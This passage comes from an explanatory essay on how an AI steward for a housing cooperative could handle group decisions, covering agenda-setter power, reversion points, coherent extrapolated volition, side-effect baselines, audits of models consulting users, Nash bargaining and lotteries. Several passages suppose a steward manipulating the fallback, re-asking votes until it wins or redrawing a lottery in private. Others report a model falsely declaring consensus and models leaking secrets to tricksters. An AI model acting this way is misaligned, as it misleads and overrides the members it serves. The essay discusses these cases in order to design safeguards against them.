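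Developers have already combined drafting and prediction. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes a system that uses the language model GPT-4o to write a statement that as many people as possible in a given group would support, and to predict how much a particular person would like a statement. The system uses both abilities to produce a short set of statements that represents the whole range of opinion in proportion. This is a good use of the combination, but if the developers changed the goal from finding the statement with the most supporters to finding the largest budget with enough supporters, the same abilities would solve the problem of Romer and Rosenthal's setter.

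Researchers have also trained language models to stand in for absent participants, as in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). A steward with accurate models of its members would no longer need to leave a margin for error. It could ask for 80 thousand when doubt about the vote might otherwise have led it to settle for 60. Members would also get some benefit, because fewer votes would fail.

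The steward might also influence what members know about their own interests. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), neither side knows which outcome would suit the voter best, and the proposer decides how much information to produce about this. A steward that decides which parts of the building to inspect is in a similar position.

A steward that administers the fallback can change the reversion point, which removes the model's most important protection. If the rule is "urgent repairs only", the steward decides what is urgent. It could also neglect the old roof so that members approve a more expensive new one. In Hillsboro, Oregon, the school district began the 1987 year without buses, two weeks before a vote on its levy. Some parents called this "blackmail", and voters rejected the levy anyway. Describing the fallback also gives the steward some power. If the true reversion point is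 30 thousand but members believe it is 10 thousand, the steward can get 70 thousand approved instead of 50 thousand.

The closest direct evidence comes from Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. A language model played three representatives, each with instructions to get the most points for its own group. One of them made a single final offer, and all three voted. In the main experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, one no vote was enough to give every group its fallback payoff (what bargaining theorists call the disagreement point). In one game, the choices were:

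| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The language model proposed too much for itself, so the second representative voted no and everyone received the fallback, which gave the model 41. Romer and Rosenthal's setter would have offered the other compromise and received 57.

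This was typical. Two of the four plans in each game were better than the fallback for everyone, but the proposer offered one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one in 31 games, about as many as if it had chosen at random. Every offer that benefited all three groups passed, and every offer that harmed one of them failed.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule in games where the groups' interests conflicted, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than the fallback would have. In a further test, Ali told the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, reminded it of the threshold, and told it to assume that groups vote for their own gain. These additions made the proposer act more like Romer and Rosenthal's setter. Of the plans that could pass, it chose the best one for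 its own group about 32 percentage points more often.

These were small, artificial games with known payoffs, and the same model played all three roles. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. A more capable steward would probably miss fewer agreements, but it would be better at finding the most that members will tolerate.

### Reducing the steward's power

The cooperative could separate the roles by having the steward draft proposals, a different system predict support, and the treasurer administer the fallback from a written list. If the steward and the predicting system are built on the same language model, the check is weaker because they may make the same mistakes.

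However, hiding all predictions from the drafter would be a mistake. Ali's proposer found far more agreements under unanimity when it could see how many groups would gain. But under majority rule, the same information could help a steward find the smallest coalition it needs. A sensible compromise is to give the drafter totals rather than each member's limit, and to show members the same totals.

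A single sentence in the drafter's instructions could also change what reaches the ballot, so members should be able to read those instructions. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a language model drafts statements for a political party from the views of agents that represent its lawmakers. It is meant to look for common ground without adding a position of its own. By contrast, under one of the drafting prompts that Low and colleagues list, the model looks for a position "held passionately by a substantial minority or slim majority".

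**The cooperative should set the reversion point before anyone drafts a proposal.** Otherwise the steward can choose the fallback that makes its plan look best. The rule should state what the steward will pay for after a failed vote, how much it can spend, and for how long. Every ballot should include these terms and any money the cooperative will receive regardless of the result, because Oregon's voters seem to have overlooked their state aid.

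**Allowing rival proposals.** Suppose the steward proposes 80 thousand, the reversion point is 0, and any ten members can put forward an alternative. If ten members propose 40 thousand, the cooperative can first vote between the two proposals. The 40 thousand proposal would win, because 80 members prefer it and the other 20 like both equally. In a second vote, everyone would accept 40 thousand over the reversion point, so it would pass even with a two-thirds threshold. Rival proposals limit the steward's power, but a high threshold still creates gridlock.

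They can also bring back majority cycles when proposals cover several issues. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that a single setter has the advantage of always producing a decision. The cooperative can keep some of that advantage by requiring a separate vote on each subject, which also makes bundling harder.

If members don't have time to write alternatives, the steward can pick a member at random to choose the proposal. *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) examines this approach. With a reversion point of 0, any of the five members' favourite budgets would pass under simple majority. The budget would average 40 thousand and never exceed 60 thousand, compared with 80 thousand when the steward chooses the proposal.

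## Waiting, or returning the question to the group

After a failed vote, members often want more time before they accept the reversion point. The AI can avoid choosing for them by leaving the question open or asking them again, but either response can still affect who gets their way.

### Acting only where people agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.

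Wishes cohere, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many people share them strongly and few strongly object. A strong and clear preference of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent, so this differs from a majority vote. A wish counts for less if it is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or would be incomprehensible today to the person who supposedly holds it.

Yudkowsky wanted blocking to be easier than acting, because steering people into a narrow set of futures takes away far more of their options than ruling out a narrow set does. Predictions about people's wishes also become less reliable the further the AI extrapolates, but he thought a distant prediction was still good enough for a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not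 justify encouraging people to eat cheesecake, but probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself".

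Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, separates local disagreement from total disagreement. If people agree that they don't want an AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and leave the toppings alone. If people seem to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably defined people's wishes badly and should rethink the definition.

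The cooperative's steward can't extrapolate anyone's wishes like this, and if it tried, it would be giving itself authority the group hadn't granted. Yudkowsky warned that even a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to. But the steward can copy the asymmetry by requiring fewer objections to pause a project than votes to start one.

Yudkowsky also saw that such rules might put "too much inertia in the system", because people would need near-unanimity even to replace the rules. He decided to keep them only if they didn't have this effect. A cooperative has the same problem if it needs a two-thirds vote to abolish its two-thirds threshold.

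### When agreement covers only some choices

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reached a similar position through welfare economics. They call an AI system socially aligned if it respects the preferences of everyone it affects, not just its operator's. Ideally, society would rank every option, but people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial ordering. A socially aligned system must not contradict it, but the ordering doesn't determine the choice between B and C.

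The cooperative's maintenance budget shows how little a partial ordering may settle. All 100 members prefer 20 thousand to any smaller budget and 60 thousand to any larger one. They don't all agree on any two budgets in between, because those who favour 20 want the lower one and those who favour 60 want the higher. Korinek and Balwit suggest relaxing the standard to near-universal agreement. If 80 percent is enough, the members also rank 30 above anything smaller and 50 above anything larger. They still can't rank the budgets from 30 to 50 against each other, and this range is the same as the gridlock interval under a two-thirds threshold.

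Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a chatbot with millions of users would get even less guidance. Sometimes people agree that an operator should be free to choose, as when a company designs a new product. Otherwise, any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit leave the conflict to political and legal institutions.

Waiting is one of these contentious choices, and it can go against a preference that every member shares. Suppose the steward spends nothing until the members approve a budget, but every member would rather it spent 20 thousand than nothing. By Korinek and Balwit's definition, its inaction contradicts the group's preferences. The steward still has no mandate to spend the 20 thousand, but the members have a good reason to authorise a minimum in advance.

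### Three meanings of "do nothing"

Suppose the members tell the steward to do nothing until they decide. The lift contract ends on 31 December, and roofers are halfway through a job that needs a second payment. The instruction could mean at least three things:

| Instruction | Lift contract | Half-finished roof |
|---|---|---|
| Keep things as they are today | Renew it | Send the roofers home and leave the roof half open |
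| Finish what is already under way | Let it run until 31 December and end | Pay the roofers to complete the job |
| Take no further action | Let it run until 31 December and end | Miss the payment, so the roofers leave when they choose |

Researchers at DeepMind dealt with the same ambiguity in 2018, when they were trying to stop AI agents from causing side effects such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent this score at each step:

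score = reward for the task − β × distance from the baseline

Here β sets how much side effects matter, and the baseline is the state that the designers compare with the actual state of the world. They tested different baselines in small grid worlds.

A starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only had to walk to a goal. Under two of the three ways of measuring distance from the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could never return once the customer had eaten the sushi. A steward told to keep things as they are might similarly renew a lift contract that the members were content to let expire.

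An inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Measuring the penalty against this baseline solved the sushi problem but caused another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

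Krakovna and colleagues got better results when they used as a baseline what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They pointed out that this baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver stops steering. Spilling coffee in the car looks harmless compared with a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but they thought it would be hard to define such a baseline for every possible task.

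As on the winding road, stopping work on a half-finished roof does more damage than carrying on. But the cooperative's problem is easier than DeepMind's because the cooperative can list the steward's running tasks and define what "doing nothing" means for each. Heating and insurance should continue. Contractors should reach a safe stopping point, and contracts should end on their scheduled dates unless the members have approved an extension.

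### Whom waiting favours

If 60 members want a new roof and 40 don't, the 40 get their way for as long as the steward waits. They also have a reason to prolong the discussion by asking for another report or not answering questions. Like a high threshold, a steward that waits whenever members disagree would therefore give a permanent advantage to those who want to keep things as they are.

The usual reply is that some actions, such as selling the garden, cannot be undone, while a cooperative that waits can still sell next year. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

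The earlier formula for acting under uncertainty can include it. As before, p is the probability that action is right, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Let c be the cost of delay when action is right, and suppose that the delay will reveal whether it is. The expected results are:

acting now = pG − (1 − p)L

waiting = p(G − c)

Waiting is better when pc is less than (1 − p)L. The next table uses the earlier invented figures for G and L, and assumes that a month's delay costs 1,000 for the garden and 500 for the roof inspection.

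| Action | Probability that it is right | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the garden | 95% | 25,000 | 46,550 |
| Book a roof inspection | 50% | 800 | 650 |

The garden sale passes the earlier 90 percent test, but waiting is still much better. There is only an even chance that the inspection is needed, but the steward should book it now because an unnecessary inspection does little harm and a leak gets worse.

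Whether to wait depends on what the group could learn in the meantime. If a survey of the garden will arrive within the month, the delay is worthwhile. If the members already know the facts but want different things, another month helps only if they use it to talk or to draft a better proposal.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since a buyer may withdraw or a roof may rot. Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure of side effects suggests a way to check for this, by averaging the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Suppose the cooperative could keep the garden, lease it, build on it or sell it. Selling now rules out the other three options, a loss of 0.75. Waiting rules out at most the sale, if the buyer withdraws, which is a loss of 0.25.

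Both figures compare the result with the options available today. If the baseline were inaction instead, waiting would score 0 even if the buyer gave up, because waiting would be the baseline. The steward would then never account for losses caused by its own delays.

The measure also counts every option equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some options far more than others and suggest adding weights. Members who need the money from the sale would put a large weight on keeping the buyer, while those who use the garden would not. Reversibility is a good reason for a short delay, but it can't settle a disagreement about which options matter.

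### Who chooses the rule: the audit of August 2026

Instead of waiting, a system can explain the choice to the group and ask. Du's audit of recommendations for two users, described earlier, tested when language models do this. One rule favoured the option with the highest total rating, and the other favoured the option whose lower rating from the two users was highest.

Du used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets from real film ratings. In each thousand, the two rules disagreed in 600 cases. Both users had the same favourite in another 200, and in the last 200 they had different favourites but the two rules agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each answered every case under three conditions, which gave 18,000 responses:

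- The user asked for a recommendation and didn't mention who should choose the rule.
- The user kept the choice, telling the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different options.
- The user delegated the choice, telling the model to pick a reasonable approach, make a recommendation and briefly explain it.

The table gives the share of responses in which the model committed to one option.

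| Case and condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree, choice unspecified | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Rules disagree, user keeps the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules disagree, user delegates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same favourite, user keeps the choice | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |
| Different favourites but rules agree, user keeps the choice | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |

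When the rules disagreed and the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to pick. They usually made a recommendation when both people had the same favourite, so they weren't just being unhelpful.

The models differed most when the two people had different favourites but both rules picked the same option. GPT nearly always asked, while Claude usually made a recommendation. Asking may have been justified, because a third reasonable rule might have picked something else. But a steward as cautious as GPT would ask its members many questions whose answers would not change the decision.

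In the test case described earlier, option C had the highest total and option D was best for the less satisfied person. When the user didn't say who should choose, GPT recommended C. When the user kept the choice, GPT explained that one approach led to C and the other to D, and asked which to use. When the user delegated the choice, GPT and Qwen chose C, and Claude chose D.

In the cases where the rules disagreed, delegation guaranteed an answer, but not that the answer would follow a particular rule. This table shows how often the chosen option had the highest total. In nearly all the other cases, the chosen option was the one whose lower rating was highest.

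| Model | Invented ratings, unspecified | Invented ratings, delegated | Film ratings, unspecified | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

On film ratings, Qwen would usually have chosen the option with the highest total for two people who delegated to it, while Claude would more often have chosen the option that protected the less satisfied person. When Du repeated an identical request for 250 of the invented cases, GPT changed its choice in 8 percent, Qwen in 10 percent and Claude in about 20 percent. The result of delegating therefore depends on the model's tendencies, and indirectly on its maker.

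In the audit, these models consulted the user when instructed to and rarely did otherwise, so the results don't show that they can judge when to ask. The delegation request also asked for an explanation, which may have changed some choices by itself. The film ratings came from people who had never planned to watch anything together.

Another problem is that only one person was asking. The prompt presented the ratings as belonging to "You" and "Other", so the model returned the choice to one of the two people affected. In the example, that person rates option D a 4 and option C a 1, and would have an obvious reason to prefer the rule that picks D. The other person rates C a 9 and D a 4. If the model had asked both, each could have chosen the rule that favoured them, leaving them no closer to a decision.

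Explaining what each rule would decide is honest, but it turns a question about fairness into a vote on the options. For conflicts that keep coming up, a steward should ask members which rule to use before anyone knows whom it will favour. For instance, members could agree in advance that when two households want the garden on the same Saturday, it goes to the one that has used it less.

### Asking more than one person

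Asking a whole group is harder than asking one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models on several tasks, including arranging a meeting between simulated people with different calendars. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 69.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5 percent.

Most models did worse when people revealed their availability only if asked. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2 to 75.0 percent. Llama-3-70B, a much older model, often settled on a time before asking for missing information, and once declared a consensus after a participant had said they weren't free. A steward could similarly report that the members agree when it has heard from only some of them.

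Keeping track of separate people seems to be the main difficulty. In a further test of four older models, a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars, and success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points under the same constraints. This suggests that the steward should work from a written record of who has answered and what they said, rather than from its memory of the conversation.

These results come from simulated people, so the exact rates may not hold for real groups. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the people. Scheduling also has a correct answer that everyone can check, unlike a dispute about the garden.

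More rounds of questions can create a privacy problem. In a different task, models had to answer authorised users while keeping confidential information from others, some of whom tried to trick the models into revealing it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A steward that goes back and forth between members about who can afford a higher charge has more chances to reveal something a member told it privately.

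The steward also needs to know whose answer counts. When the researchers gave a junior employee authority over a task, three of four models followed the stated authority as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, apparently because it partly relied on job titles. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* recommends basing authority on an explicit policy that people can inspect and letting users contest the assistant's decisions. In a cooperative of equals, the policy should count the chair's reply as one vote, however quickly it arrives.

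### When to ask, how often, and what happens at the deadline

The steward should ask the members when their answer could change what it does and the matter is worth their time. Two minutes from each of 100 members adds up to more than three hours, which is reasonable for a decision about a new roof but not about a light bulb. The steward shouldn't ask when every rule the members accept leads to the same option, or when a standing instruction already covers the case.

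An AI that returns a question to the group should put it to everyone affected, name the options, and say what happens if nobody answers. It should also say who would be worse off under each option, because the person who raised the question may gain the most from a particular answer.

**Two rounds are usually enough.** In the first, the steward gathers answers, and in the second, it presents a redrafted proposal or new facts. If the steward keeps asking the same question, it can stop when it gets the answer it wants. A proposal that has a 20 percent chance of passing each time because of chance differences in turnout has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five votes. A third round should therefore require a request from the members, not just the steward's wish for a clearer answer.

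The steward can find the deadline by working backwards from the date when an option disappears. The lift contract ends on 31 December. If the lift company needs two weeks' notice, the members must decide by 17 December. If they need two rounds of a week each, the first must open by 3 December. If the steward first raised the matter on 16 December, it would in practice be choosing the reversion point for the members.

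When the deadline passes without a mandate, the steward should look for a short extension that keeps the options open, such as a one-month lift contract. The members must have authorised such extensions beforehand and set a limit on their cost. Each should end on a fixed date, and the steward shouldn't be able to renew it without a vote. Otherwise, members who like the present arrangement could keep it indefinitely by never answering.

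If no extension is available, the steward should apply the reversion point the members adopted, even if the steward predicts that most of them would now prefer something else. In the lift case, it might take the lift out of use on 1 January, tell everyone why, and open a new vote the same day.

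## Acting on a compromise, a lottery or a division

If nobody settles the contract in time and the lift stops on 1 January, every member may dislike the result. To avoid this, the members could authorise the steward, before any dispute arises, to look for an outcome that gives each side something. The steward could pick an option between the two sides' positions, choose by lottery, or give different members different things.

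### Sharing the gains from agreement

Suppose two households have to divide a refund of 100, and neither gets anything unless they agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. If the first household receives x, and the two would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the product is:

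(x − d₁) × (100 − x − d₂)

If both would otherwise get nothing, the best division is 50 each, because that gives the largest product of the two shares, 2,500. A division of 60 and 40 gives 2,400.

If the first household instead gets 30 when the talks fail, and the second still gets nothing, the best division is 65 and 35. Each household then gains 35 over its fallback, and the product of these gains is 1,225, compared with 1,000 for an even split. The first household gets 15 more than before, although the refund is no larger and the fallback never takes effect.

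Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions. No other option would help one side without hurting the other, and the two sides are treated alike when their positions are alike. The solution also stays the same when a losing option is removed, or when one side measures its gains on a different scale. The last condition helps a steward that works with members' ratings, because a household that doubles all its numbers doubles every product, which leaves the same option on top. A household can still gain by overstating its fallback, since every extra 10 it claims brings it another 5. The steward should therefore take the fallback from the group's rules and not from the parties.

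The fallback also affects which side a compromise favours. Suppose one member wants a maintenance budget of 20 thousand, another wants 60 thousand, and each dislikes a budget in proportion to how far it is from their own figure.

| Budget if they don't agree | Nash's solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 thousand |
| 40 thousand | 40 thousand, because any change makes one of them worse off |
| 80 thousand | 60 thousand |

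A budget of 0 is 20 below what the first member wants and 60 below what the second wants, so the second would lose much more if they failed to agree. In bargaining, a low reversion point lowers the budget because it strengthens the member who would lose least from it. It had the opposite effect when a steward that liked spending controlled the ballot.

Nash's solution requires an outcome that everyone likes at least as much as the fallback. Two households may well find one, but 100 members often won't. If the fallback is the current budget of 40 thousand, any change would leave the 20 members who want exactly that amount worse off.

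### Compromises that an AI writes

Most disputes are about more than a sum of money, so someone has to put the compromise into words. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports a test of the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that does this. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, for example 32, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes, using a rule such as the Schulze method, and returns the top-ranked statements to the group. The members vote on these and criticise the winner, and the system drafts a revised set.

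Just over 56 percent of the study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants also rated the system's statements clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas sharing opinions alone did not reduce division.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election rather than the drafting. It also reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. Developers can adjust this balance by changing the rule that counts the predicted rankings. People still have to spend time reading, writing and coming back for each round. Low and colleagues built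 their website of AI representatives partly to avoid this.

Members can prefer one statement to another without consenting to an action, and agreeable wording can hide a disagreement. All 100 members might endorse "a sound roof at a reasonable price" without the steward knowing whether to accept a quote of 40 thousand for repairs or 90 thousand for a new roof. Standard training may make such wording more likely because, as Halpern and colleagues mention, its Borda-like rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones. The steward can check by showing members both quotes and asking which one fits the statement. If they divide as they did before, the statement hasn't resolved their disagreement.

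*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's more basic objection that a system optimised for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. According to Volpe, Habermas never said that discussion should aim at consensus. A steward that needs an instruction by a deadline has a practical reason to look for common ground, but it should publish the remaining objections next to any statement of that common ground.

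People can also agree to a plan they are unhappy with. In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) simulated this with groups of three AI agents planning a day trip. The agents took turns to talk and propose itineraries, and accepted or rejected each proposal by majority vote. A meeting ended when all three said they were satisfied, or after 100 turns. Another language model then scored from 1 to 10 how well the final plan suited each agent. Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each level of conflict.

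| | Aligned preferences | Mixed preferences | Conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Meetings that reached consensus | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Agents with a score of 4 or lower | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The bottom row amounts to one agent in 150 when preferences were aligned and 17 in 150 when they conflicted. In one meeting, the others kept rejecting the proposals of an agent called Elena and then urged her to wrap up. She agreed, and her score for the final plan was 3. In another meeting, a third agent noticed that Noah had lost two votes and proposed an itinerary that included what he wanted.

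No people took part, and a language model did the scoring, so the percentages don't predict how often real groups leave someone unhappy. They are still a reason for the steward to ask each member privately how well a compromise suits them, and to look at the lowest answers as well as the average. When preferences conflicted, the agents accepted fewer proposals from whoever spoke first, and most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after asking the others what they wanted. A steward should likewise ask members what they want before it drafts a proposal.

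### Using a lottery as the fallback

A majority has little reason to compromise if it gets its way whenever the talks fail. Suppose 55 members want to turn a spare room into a gym and 45 want a workshop. Everyone values their favourite at 100 and the other side's at 0. They could also make it a guest room, which everyone values at 80.

In a random ballot, each member names one option, and the group adopts the option on one ballot drawn at random. The gym then has a 55 percent chance and the workshop 45 percent.

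| Outcome | Value to the 55 | Value to the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 |
| Random ballot, on average | 55 | 45 |
| Guest room | 80 | 80 |

If a majority vote follows failed talks, the 55 will refuse the guest room and take the gym, but both sides do better with the guest room if the fallback is a random ballot.

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) turned this idea into a voting method. Each voter fills in a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn fallback ballot wins. Heitzig and Simmons point out that the status quo is no better a fallback than a majority vote, because anyone who likes the status quo can then block every proposal.

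Unlike most voting methods, the fallback ballot gives members no reason to vote tactically. A member's fallback ballot matters only if it is the one that decides, and in that case the member wants it to name their true favourite. The consensus ballot can fail if two members expect each other to refuse a compromise, because neither can produce unanimity alone. The lottery then goes ahead even if everybody likes it less than the compromise. Heitzig and Simmons prove that this outcome isn't stable when voters can coordinate, so the steward should name the likely compromise and give members time to talk before they vote.

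The lottery also fails to encourage compromise when the majority is large. If 85 members wanted the gym, random ballot would be worth 85 to them, so they would refuse a guest room worth 80. But the lottery would be worth only 74.5 to the average member, less than the compromise.

**A lottery is a bad way to make an irreversible decision.** If 45 of 100 members wanted to sell the garden, a random ballot would have a 45 percent chance of selling it, and no later draw could reverse the sale. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, recommend lotteries only for frequent decisions that aren't momentous. They add that no option on the ballot may violate anyone's basic rights, because stubborn voters always have a small chance of getting an extreme result. An option that only one member in 100 supports is more likely than not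 to win at least once in 69 draws. Closing the lift that ten members depend on should therefore never be on such a ballot.

Frequent use also makes a lottery fair to a minority. The 45 workshop supporters would lose all of ten similar decisions under majority rule, but the chance of that under random ballot is about 0.25 percent. For a minority of ten members, that chance is still 35 percent. Such a group might do better with a rule that gives people more weight after each loss, which Heitzig and colleagues cite as "perpetual voting".

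Members must also be able to trust the draw. A steward that draws in private could reject a result and draw again. The cooperative can prevent this if, before the draw, it numbers the ballots and names a public source of random numbers, such as Saturday's national lottery.

### Approval that depends on other people's approval

In a group of 100 voters, a single refusal prevents a unanimous consensus. Heitzig and colleagues designed a later method, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), to address this. Each voter controls an equal share of the winning probability, here 1 percent, and rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means "I approve this option if fewer than 30 percent of voters don't approve it." A rating of 0 means the voter never approves the option, and 100 means the voter always does. The method finds the largest set of voters whose conditions all hold together. Each voter's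 share then goes to the most widely approved option among those the voter approves.

Suppose all 100 members rate their favourite 100, the guest room 1 and the remaining option 0. Each member then approves the guest room only if everyone else does. They all do, so it is certain to win. If one gym supporter lowers the guest room's rating to 0, hoping to keep a 1 percent chance for the gym, everyone else's condition fails and the chances return to 55 percent for the gym and 45 percent for the workshop. If approvals were unconditional, that member would have gained slightly at the others' expense.

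The method also allows partial agreement. If 20 workshop supporters refuse the guest room outright, the other 80 members can rate it 21. The guest room then has an 80 percent chance of being chosen, and the workshop has a 20 percent chance.

Heitzig and colleagues also studied the Nash Lottery, which chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of all the voters' expected ratings. With honest ratings, it would also pick the guest room for certain. If there were no guest room, it would give the gym a 55 percent chance and the workshop 45 percent. But nobody knows how to work out its result by hand, and a voter who raises one option's rating can increase another option's chance.

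The team compared these two methods with eight others in almost 3 million simulated decisions. Satisfaction, measured on a scale from each voter's least-liked option to their favourite, averaged about 67 percent under four common majority methods, 61 percent under MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and 57 percent under random ballot. The average voter therefore gave up some satisfaction for a fairer division of power. Heitzig and colleagues describe coin flips under MaxParC as a rare last resort, but the method chose a winner without using chance in only about 19 percent of the simulations. A group that adopts MaxParC should expect chance to play a part quite often, unless its ballots usually contain a good compromise.

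They also ran an online experiment in which 616 people, in groups of five, voted on how to divide money. Computer players filled empty places in about half the rounds. After eight rounds of plurality voting and eight of MaxParC, the participants chose a method for the last two rounds, and 32 percent chose MaxParC. If everyone had been rational and self-interested, about 45 percent would have chosen it. People who found MaxParC difficult or were usually in the majority were less likely to choose it. A cooperative would therefore find it easiest to adopt such a method before members know whether they will usually be in the majority.

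### Lotteries in model training

Some researchers want to train language models to follow a different kind of lottery, called a maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or mixture of options beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100 percent, so the gym would be certain to win, because 55 members prefer it to either alternative. A maximal lottery handles majority cycles, but unlike random ballot, it doesn't guarantee a minority any share of the probability.

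For the 23 voters in the earlier cycle, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 3/11 (27 percent), B gets 7/11 (64 percent) and C gets 1/11 (9 percent). This lottery's average margin against any single option is zero.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, optimises for a maximal lottery if training doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. The method uses no reward model and instead searches for the mixture of responses that does best against any rival mixture. They tested a related method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons between colours. Three of every five simulated raters ranked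 blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. Standard training made the model answer "red" almost every time, since red has the highest Borda count, while the lottery method made it answer "blue", the majority's favourite.

When the raters' preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time. Standard training settled on green, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it. Chance details of training can break such a tie, and users cannot tell when this has happened.

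The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model changes the result. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, studied the effect using 1,399 sets of real rankings, each from about 17 people ranking four responses. In one example, a person moved a response up in their ranking, and its probability under Nash learning fell from 59 to 45 percent. They proved that when everyone ranks all the responses, moving a response up can't lower its probability if the penalty's strength is at least 0.125. The researchers who introduced Nash learning reported results with a penalty of 0.008.

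The order of training can matter even more. With a penalty of 0.01, Holliday and colleagues split each set of rankings into two batches and calculated the result of training on them in either order. The order noticeably changed the result in about a fifth of the sets. In one case, reversing the order changed which response was practically certain. Whoever schedules the training can therefore affect the outcome, much as a steward can by choosing the order of votes in a cycle.

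Direct preference optimisation, a more common method, has neither problem, but adding a person who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability. In one example, the probability fell from 87 to 27 percent. Many of the largest effects occurred when the starting model already gave nearly all its probability to one response.

Developers can also work out the mixture each time the model answers, without changing the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) did this by comparing many candidate answers to each prompt. At the scale it tested, this gave better results than fine-tuning with the same predicted preferences.

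### Giving different people different results

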